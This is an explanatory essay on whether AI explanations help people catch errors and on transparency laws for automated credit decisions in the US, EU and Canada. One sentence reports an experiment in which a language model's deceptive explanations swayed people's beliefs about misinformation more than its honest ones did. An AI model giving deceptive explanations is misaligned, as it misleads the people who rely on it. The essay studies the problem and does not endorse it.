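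People who read neutral reasons followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Further analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests that this is because reasons weakened people's sense of when the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction had some sense of this and followed wrong predictions less often, but reasons increased reliance on wrong predictions by at least as much as on right ones. Reasons written in an extremely persuasive style, full of exaggeration, did not increase reliance further.

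People may catch more of an AI's mistakes when they see how confident it is than when they read its explanation. In experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5 per cent when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. The differences between the four kinds of help tested narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and Cohen, Kraus and colleagues conclude in their revised paper that no single kind works best everywhere. However, Marusich and colleagues had also found in 2024 that information about a model's uncertainty improved people's decisions.

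Such an estimate doesn't give a reason for the decision, so an oracle AI could provide the estimate and still be an oracle. A lender that only wants its staff to know which answers to check may therefore not need reasons, which weakens one argument for them.

Explanations can also make people too suspicious. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender rather than task-relevant factors. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

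### When checking is easier than deciding

Explanations sometimes reduce reliance on wrong answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports researcher Helena Vasconcelos's view that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task. In one earlier experiment, an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation took as much work as reading the passage, and people simply accepted the AI's answer.

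Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the way out. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can trace a suggested path and see whether it runs into a wall. On hard mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more, which suggests that they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

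The more accurate an oracle becomes, the less reason its users have to read its explanations. Suppose catching a mistake is worth a dollar and the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so a reliable check is worth 10 cents. If solving a maze takes 30 cents' worth of effort and tracing the AI's path takes 5 cents' worth, a sensible person traces the path. If checking the explanation also takes 30 cents' worth of effort, she accepts the answer without reading the explanation. If the AI is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, a check is worth 2 cents, and she won't even trace the path.

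Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that visual annotations helped clinicians make better decisions. An annotation shows a doctor where to look, and she can judge that part of the scan herself.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Expertise helped less in the MIT experiment on judging new ventures, where the AI's advice influenced experts about as much as everyone else. This may be because a dermatologist can compare the advice with visible features of the skin, while a judge of new ventures has little to compare it with.

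### Accepting an unfavourable court decision

Explanations may also help people accept decisions that go against them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

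The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling respected by a court that explained itself. Feeling respected is a benefit in itself, and trusting the court can save litigants the time and money they would have spent on a hopeless appeal. But that trust harms them if it leads them to drop an appeal they would have won.

The total number of appeals doesn't show which of these has happened. The table shows a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly.

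| | Appeals against correct rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Total appeals | Wrong rulings nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 600 | 40 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 405 | 45 | 450 | 55 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 360 | 90 | 450 | 10 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a quarter. The first discourages people equally whether or not they have a case, so more wrong rulings stand, while the second helps them tell whether they have one. The Dublin experiment measured trust and intentions after an imaginary ruling, so its results are compatible with either effect.

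Other evidence suggests that explanations may reassure people. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) found that people thought an explanation of an algorithm's purpose was fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and others in which a language model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than its honest ones did.

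A deployer benefits when people accept its decisions, whether or not its explanations are true. A lender saves money when it receives fewer complaints, so it may pay for explanations, but an invented reason that calms applicants would work as well as a faithful one. If an applicant who is turned down can't use the explanation to find an error, her acceptance is evidence that the lender treated her politely, but it doesn't show that the decision was good.

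### From measured effects to final errors

If people correct the mistakes they catch, we can use Cohen and Kraus's figures to estimate d, the share of errors corrected, in the earlier formula for final errors. The table shows the largest share of correct decisions, f, that a reviewer can overturn without increasing the total number of errors.

| System's error rate | Reviewer reads a written explanation (d = 16.2%) | Reviewer sees the AI's confidence (d = 37.5%) |
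|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| 30% | 6.9% | 16.1% |

The lender's oracle is wrong about 500 of 10,000 applicants. A reviewer who reads written explanations would correct 81 of those errors, so she would improve accuracy only if she overturned fewer than 81 of the 9,500 correct decisions. Few people are that restrained, so explanations of this kind would probably not improve the decisions overall. If the oracle's error rate were 30 per cent, she could overturn many more correct decisions and still improve accuracy.

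Explanations that merely persuade can also reduce errors, because following an accurate system more often usually helps. Suppose a system errs in 5 per cent of cases, and its reasons make a reviewer 5 percentage points more likely to follow its decisions, whether right or wrong. She then avoids errors in 4.75 per cent of all cases (0.95 × 5) and adds them in 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 5), so the final error rate falls by 4.5 percentage points. But a reviewer who always follows the system makes exactly as many errors as the system alone, so a lender that only wants her to follow it could save money by removing both the reasons and the reviewer.

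Persuading people to rely on an AI is less useful when the AI is often wrong. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right about 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, reasons reduce accuracy if they increase reliance on wrong predictions more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as reliance on right ones.

Reasons are more useful when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, as in Chan's example of the borrower who was studying, or when she can check them quickly against the file. An organisation's instructions to staff also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. A lender may therefore be able to raise d without changing its model or its explanations.

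Applicants may be best placed to check a reason that concerns their own records, such as a missed payment. The experiments on reviewers didn't test this use of reasons, because their participants were judging strangers. Finding that explanations don't help loan officers is therefore weak evidence that they wouldn't help applicants.

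## What transparency rules require and whether they change which systems are built

Loan applicants can sometimes use reasons that neither the lender nor its software supplier would pay to provide. A law can give firms an incentive to provide these reasons by penalising those that don't. Whether it also changes which systems firms build depends on what counts as a reason under the law.

### Penalties and cheap statements

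In the earlier example, giving reasons earns a company 2 dollars per application (s) but costs it 3 dollars in lost accuracy (L) and 2 dollars in other expenses (k). It would lose 3 dollars overall, so it sells an oracle.

Suppose a new law fines the company 80 dollars for each decision without reasons, and the regulator catches 5 per cent of these decisions. The expected fine per decision is then 4 dollars (80 × 0.05). Giving reasons costs the company only 3 dollars, so it replaces the oracle.

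If the regulator accepts anything that looks like a reason, the company can keep the oracle and attach a phrase such as "insufficient credit profile" to every refusal. If this costs 10 cents per application, it is far cheaper than paying the fine or giving real reasons, so the law changes the refusal letters but not the system that makes the decisions.

Let P be the expected penalty for silence, c the cost of an uninformative statement, and h the expected penalty for giving one. The company gives informative reasons only if:

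s + min(P, c + h) > L + k

The formula uses the smaller of P and c + h because a company that doesn't want to give reasons will avoid them in the cheapest way. In the first case the left side is 2 + 4 = 6 dollars, which is more than the 5 dollars on the right. In the second it is only 2.10 dollars. A fine of 8,000 dollars for silence would make no difference there, because the company isn't silent. The regulator has to check whether the statements are informative and, at 80 dollars per bad statement, catch more than about 3.6 per cent of the bad ones (2.90/80).

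This assumes that lenders recognise an uninformative statement and pay nothing for it. If they can't tell the difference, the company earns the 2 dollars either way, and the regulator must catch more than about 6.1 per cent (4.90/80).

The loss from lower accuracy, L, also matters. If L were zero, even a rule that accepted any statement would be enough, because the company would lose nothing by giving real reasons and would save the 10 cents.

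### How American lenders produce reasons

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B advises against listing more than four. It also allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

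Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, short standard phrases such as "excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender that uses a scorecard can find the right codes by subtraction. Suppose the pass mark is 140 points and an applicant scores 100. The table compares her points, which are invented, with two averages.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
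|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Payment record | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| Time at address | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 145 | 170 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she loses the most points on her debts (25), then on her payment record (20). Compared with all applicants, she loses the most on her payment record (35), then on her debts (30). The commentary accepts both methods, so the main reason can be ambiguous even with a simple scorecard. She also wouldn't learn from the letter that raising only her debt score to the average of people who barely passed would bring her to 125 points, which is still too low to pass.

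The second reason is still useful to her if she has never missed a payment, because it gives her cause to check her file. When a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, so she knows where to look (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

A lender that uses a neural network can't subtract points as it would with a scorecard, but it can use SHAP to identify and report the inputs that lowered the applicant's score most. The letter to the applicant may look exactly like one based on a scorecard, although its reasons are harder to check.

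### Did the duty keep lenders with scorecards?

The duty should favour scorecards, because their reasons take almost no effort to produce and an examiner can recompute them, but it does not forbid complex models. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, wrote that the rules had "built-in flexibility" for AI, according to regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020).

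The evidence on what lenders chose is indirect, and some of it is European. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites research in which banks tended to prefer simpler models that were accurate enough, which Górski says matches his own experience. The research also found that legal requirements were one of the main reasons firms adopted internal rules on explanation. In a survey about AI in legal work, where there were no such requirements, users cared more about whether a tool was effective than whether it gave explanations.

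This fits the view that law affects which systems firms choose, but banks have other reasons to keep their models simple. Their staff find simple models easier to work with, and interpretable models often predict defaults about as well as opaque ones. Górski reports that banks value interpretability mainly because it helps their developers improve the models. A bank with that motive might keep its scorecard even if applicants had no right to be told the reasons for a decision.

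Under American law, a large business that applies for credit has a weaker right to reasons for the decision than a consumer has. This difference allows a possible test: if the duty to explain decisions discourages lenders from using opaque models, they should have adopted those models sooner for large businesses than for consumers. The comparison would be imperfect, since business loans are larger and lenders often judge them individually.

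### American guidance in December 2026

For a short time the CFPB interpreted the duty strictly. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that a lender cannot excuse missing reasons by pointing to the complexity of its model. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders also cannot pick reasons from the checklist on its sample form if those reasons do not accurately describe the decision. In one of the agency's examples, which the Virginia Credit Union League repeats, a model cuts someone's credit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" is too vague a reason, and the lender must give more detail about the behaviour.

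In the formula, the circulars raised h, the expected penalty for an uninformative statement. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remains because Congress wrote it into the Act, and an applicant can still argue in court that a reason was too vague. But lenders may now expect the agency to be less strict. In July 2026, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) attributed to the agency the firmer position that proprietary and machine-learning models do not relieve lenders of their disclosure responsibilities.

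The CFPB has also changed Regulation B. Goodwin Procter's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) says the amendments affect disparate impact liability, special credit programmes and deadlines for small business lending. Disparate impact liability allows someone to challenge a policy that harms one group more than others, even if the lender did not intend this. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued on 29 October to overturn parts of it.

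None of these amendments removes the duty to give reasons, but they may affect how much lenders disclose. If applicants have fewer ways to sue over a refusal letter that mentions a postcode, sending one carries less legal risk for the lender. That lowers k, the cost of disclosure, but it also makes the reason less useful to the applicant.

Bank regulators have loosened their guidance on models too. In April 2026, three federal agencies issued a new version, published as *Model Risk Management* (2026) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because, according to the OCC, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC also rescinded its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026)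 quotes another of the three agencies as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

Supervisors are still interested in AI, however. In November 2026 PYMNTS reported that the OCC was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing it. The Federal Reserve had also warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending.

Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks must also show a refused customer all the data the AI used and give her a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). A bank could meet these duties without replacing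 an opaque model, because it can list the model's inputs without knowing how the model combines them. Even so, an applicant who finds someone else's default in her data has an informative reason to challenge the refusal.

### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant explaining the particular decision or just describing the system in general. Before the EU's highest court ruled, some national courts accepted general descriptions. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required a company to disclose only the overall weights in its model. Such weights can mislead, because income might account for half of a model's decisions on average while one applicant's refusal depended on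 her credit history.

The Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the facts. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman known in court as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too poor. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this rating. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her the information she was entitled to, and a court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

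The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the decision about her. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, and can challenge the decision. The algorithm itself, or a description of every step in the computation, would not be enough because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell her that she would have passed if her income had been 3,000 euros higher.

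The Court also ruled that when a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot simply exempt from disclosure everything that a company calls a trade secret. The procedure reduces the risk of copying, because sensitive details can go to an official without reaching rivals.

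The duty to explain the assessment fell on Dun & Bradstreet, which had sold it to the phone company. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. These rulings make the company that builds the score answer for it, which reduces the risk that a law will burden only the lender while its supplier stops trying to make models easy to explain.

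Two newer laws extend the right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, entitles loan applicants to a clear explanation, human intervention and a review when automated processing of personal data plays any part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers other high-risk uses too, such as recruitment, and gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027.

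Even then, Article 86 may add little for loan applicants. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that the directive applies instead in credit scoring.

None of these laws requires lenders to use a particular kind of model. A lender can calculate how much more income an applicant needed by running an opaque model with different incomes. If courts find that answer sufficient, the Court's ruling will change the explanations lenders give more than the models they build.

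### Canada's rules for banks and insurers

*Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The deadline matches Guideline E-23, a set of standards for managing model risk that takes effect on 1 May 2027. A 2022 bill would have entitled individuals to reasons too, but it lapsed in January 2025.

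A regulator can employ specialists and see many decisions at once, so it may notice faults that no single applicant could. It can also press a bank to choose a simpler model if the bank cannot explain a complex one.

### Explanations that comply but do not help

A firm can meet a legal duty to explain and still leave people no better informed. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". In studies he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods, which highlighted passages of text instead of giving the facts and arguments they were used to. SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so.

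Better presentation would not solve the problem if the explanation cannot show what the applicant needs to know. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that several common explanation methods cannot show that a particular decision was wrong, even when the reader has sound instincts about lending.

Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80 per cent. By that standard, refusing an applicant is wrong if her true chance, given the facts in her file, is above 80 per cent. One refused applicant earns 30,000 dollars and learns that she would have been accepted with 30,100. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. She objects that two such similar people should get the same answer. If she is right, the model must be wrong about one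 of them, but its mistake may have been to accept the person earning 30,100 dollars, in which case it was correct to refuse her.

A LIME explanation shows even less. Suppose LIME reports that a higher income would have lowered her score slightly. If income should help and LIME's simple model fits closely enough, the complex model's estimates must be wrong for someone like her, but they may not be wrong by enough to change the decision. The complex model might put her chance of repaying at 60 per cent, and at 58 per cent with a little more income, when the true figures are 57 and 59. Both true figures are well below 80 per cent, so the refusal is right.

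Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts sufficient to produce the model's decision in most similar cases. All three methods can reveal an error in a case similar to the applicant's, which she can cite when asking for a review. But most models make some errors in cases similar to most people's, so such an error is weak evidence against any one decision.

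A true explanation can even draw attention away from a mistake. Suppose a loan applicant's file contains a stranger's default, and the lender tells her, correctly, that she would have got the loan with 5,000 dollars more income. She may spend a year trying to earn more without learning about the default. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) concludes that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and proposes letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. If the applicant could remove the default and run the model again, she would see that it approved her.

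Papers disagree about how far the law tolerates weak explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that legal rights to explanation are weak because they usually do not require the explanation to be faithful. Someone who disputes a LIME explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, which the lender can disown. The Court's phrase "actually applied" suggests a stricter standard, since an explanation that names factors the model never used does not describe what the company did. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes a middle position and ranks explanation methods by how well their faithfulness, stability and simplicity match the AI Act's requirements.

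*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a more modest improvement. A lender would attach to each explanation a card stating in plain language which conclusions the reader can and cannot draw. For example, a card could warn the applicant with 30,000 dollars that a raise of 100 dollars will not help if something else in her file gets worse. Cards would reduce false hopes but would not supply the missing evidence.

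### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give a lender grounds to reverse its rejection of an applicant. The applicant may show that her file contains false information and that the model would have accepted her without it. She may have a relevant fact that the model does not use, such as a signed contract for a new job. Or equally good models may produce different decisions about her.

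The last kind relies on the Rashomon effect. Suppose a lender trains 20 equally good models, of which 13 would refuse an applicant and 7 would accept her. Then 13 models are wrong if she should get the loan, and 7 are wrong if she should not, so a model picked at random has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

The disagreement between the models shows that the lender's answer depended partly on an arbitrary choice between them. The 35 per cent figure is not the chance that her refusal is wrong, because if she should be refused, all 13 models that refused her are right. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at her file again, but it does not prove that she deserves the loan.

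Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU already have some legal rights to these kinds of evidence. If courts agree, the right to challenge a decision will become more useful. Lenders still may not change which systems they use, because they can provide all three kinds of evidence without an interpretable model. A lender running a neural network that nobody can follow can show applicants their data, let them test changes, accept new documents and report how often its models disagree.

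Górski's solution, a form of algorithmic justifiability, would also leave the model unchanged. Lenders would justify each decision with the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them. Applicants could check and dispute these justifications, but a lender could write excellent ones for an oracle's answers.

### Making firms justify their secrecy

Many systems are opaque because firms prefer to keep them secret, even though they could explain them. Courts have sometimes accepted this. Górski describes a case about the bail and parole program COMPAS in which judges tolerated its secrecy because the decision had a separate rationale.

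Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, would require firms and public bodies to do more to justify such secrecy. In economics, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, but may put its own interests first, as when a mechanic recommends unnecessary repairs. Cofone and Strandburg treat anyone who makes important decisions about people, including many private firms, as to some extent an agent of the public. Secrecy makes it hard for the public to see whether the agent is doing its job.

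Firms usually defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game the system or that rivals would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these dangers can be real, but they would not accept a firm's claim without checking it. Secrecy can also hide bias, or a cheap model the firm never bothered to improve. They also cite research in which making a model transparent improved its predictions despite some gaming.

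Their proposal starts with information that is safe to publish, namely how often a system is wrong, in which direction and about whom. Large differences between social groups, or between one kind of error and another, would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure. The firm could rebut that presumption by explaining the differences. If the firm failed to do so, a regulator or court could order it to reveal more.

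In the lender's case, 2 of the 80 acceptances are wrong (2.5 per cent), as are 3 of the 20 refusals (15 per cent). This difference suggests that the lender may be refusing people too readily, since it pays for defaults but loses only a little profit when it refuses a good applicant.

The same errors look different when the regulator groups applicants by whether they would repay. Of the 81 who would repay, the lender refuses 3, or about 4 per cent. Of the 19 who would default, it accepts 2, or about 11 per cent. By this measure the lender looks generous. A rule based on error patterns therefore has to specify the measure in advance, or each side will choose the one that suits it. The rule also has to make lenders find out how many of their refusals were wrong, or they could avoid further disclosure by not checking.

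Who receives the information matters as much as how much the firm reveals. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish three audiences: the people a system decides about, the public and the firm's competitors. An applicant needs to know what counted against her, while the public needs error rates and a description of the training data and main design choices. Full details of the model could go only to a regulator or court, as trade secrets do under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Tailoring disclosure to each audience lowers k, because competitors and people trying to game the system learn less. It also weakens the argument that a firm must choose between secrecy and full disclosure.

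The proposal targets secrecy, so it would most affect a firm that hides a simple model. It would do less for an applicant refused because of the output of a neural network that the lender itself cannot understand. Cofone and Strandburg point out that firms can disclose a lot about even the most opaque system, such as its data and error rates, but these disclosures would not tell the applicant why she was refused.

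### Four kinds of rule compared

Rules affect the choice of system differently depending on the cheapest way to comply with them. The table compares four designs.

| Rule | Cheapest way to comply | Likely effect on which systems firms build |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for individuals | Keep the oracle and add post-hoc explanations | Small, unless someone checks the reasons |
| Interpretable models only | Build the simplest model that meets the definition | Large |
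| Audits | Keep the oracle and correct the faults that auditors test for | Moderate, if opaque models are harder to get approved |
| Public disclosure by developers | Publish general facts about the system | Small, unless buyers act on them |

A duty to give individual reasons can help applicants more than other transparency rules, especially applicants with errors in their files. Its effect on which system a lender chooses depends on h, the expected penalty for a bad reason. An examiner can check a scorecard's reasons by redoing the subtraction. With a neural network, the examiner and the lender may use different explanation methods and reach different answers. If the law presumes a reason is false unless the lender can show it is true, opaque models become riskier to use, and some lenders will prefer a scorecard. Opaque models have the advantage if the applicant or regulator must prove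 the reason is false.

Requiring interpretable models is the most direct approach, but it does not guarantee that anyone gets reasons, because a lender could keep its scorecard secret. The requirement does make it easier to get companies to give reasons. Once the company in the example has accepted losing 3 dollars to lower accuracy, supplying reasons costs another 2 dollars and earns 2, so even a weak duty would be enough to make it supply them.

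The main objection is the loss of accuracy, which may be substantial for a lender with little data. Lawmakers would also have to define "interpretable", and firms would press for a definition that includes their existing products. The requirement is easiest to defend for decisions such as ordinary consumer credit, where the loss is usually small.

Audits leave firms free to use the most accurate model, so they cost less where L is large. Economic models of lending suggest that an audit aimed at a specific kind of misconduct can work better than a ban on complex models. But an audited system can remain just as much of an oracle to applicants. An audit changes which model a firm chooses only if an opaque model takes longer to approve or is more likely to fail. Canada's guideline could change that choice if supervisors insist on explanations they can follow. The American guidance of April 2026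 probably won't, because banks face no criticism for departing from it.

An audit can also support a duty to give reasons. An auditor could take a random sample of refusal letters and rerun the model with the stated reason removed. If a letter gives an applicant's debts as the reason but her score barely changes when the auditor sets them to zero, the letter is misleading. In the earlier example, finding and fining 4 per cent of uninformative statements would be enough to make the company give real reasons, provided its customers can tell real reasons from uninformative ones. Checking a sample is much cheaper than reviewing every letter, and it doesn't require the regulator to decide which models are simple enough.

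Public disclosure by developers can raise s if buyers prefer suppliers that disclose more. Banks are more likely to have this preference than individual borrowers. Lenders can't learn from most such disclosures whether a simpler model would have been adequate, but they could if developers had to compare their models with interpretable ones, as Rudin proposes. A lender that saw a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would have little reason to buy the oracle, and a developer that expected this would have less reason to build it.
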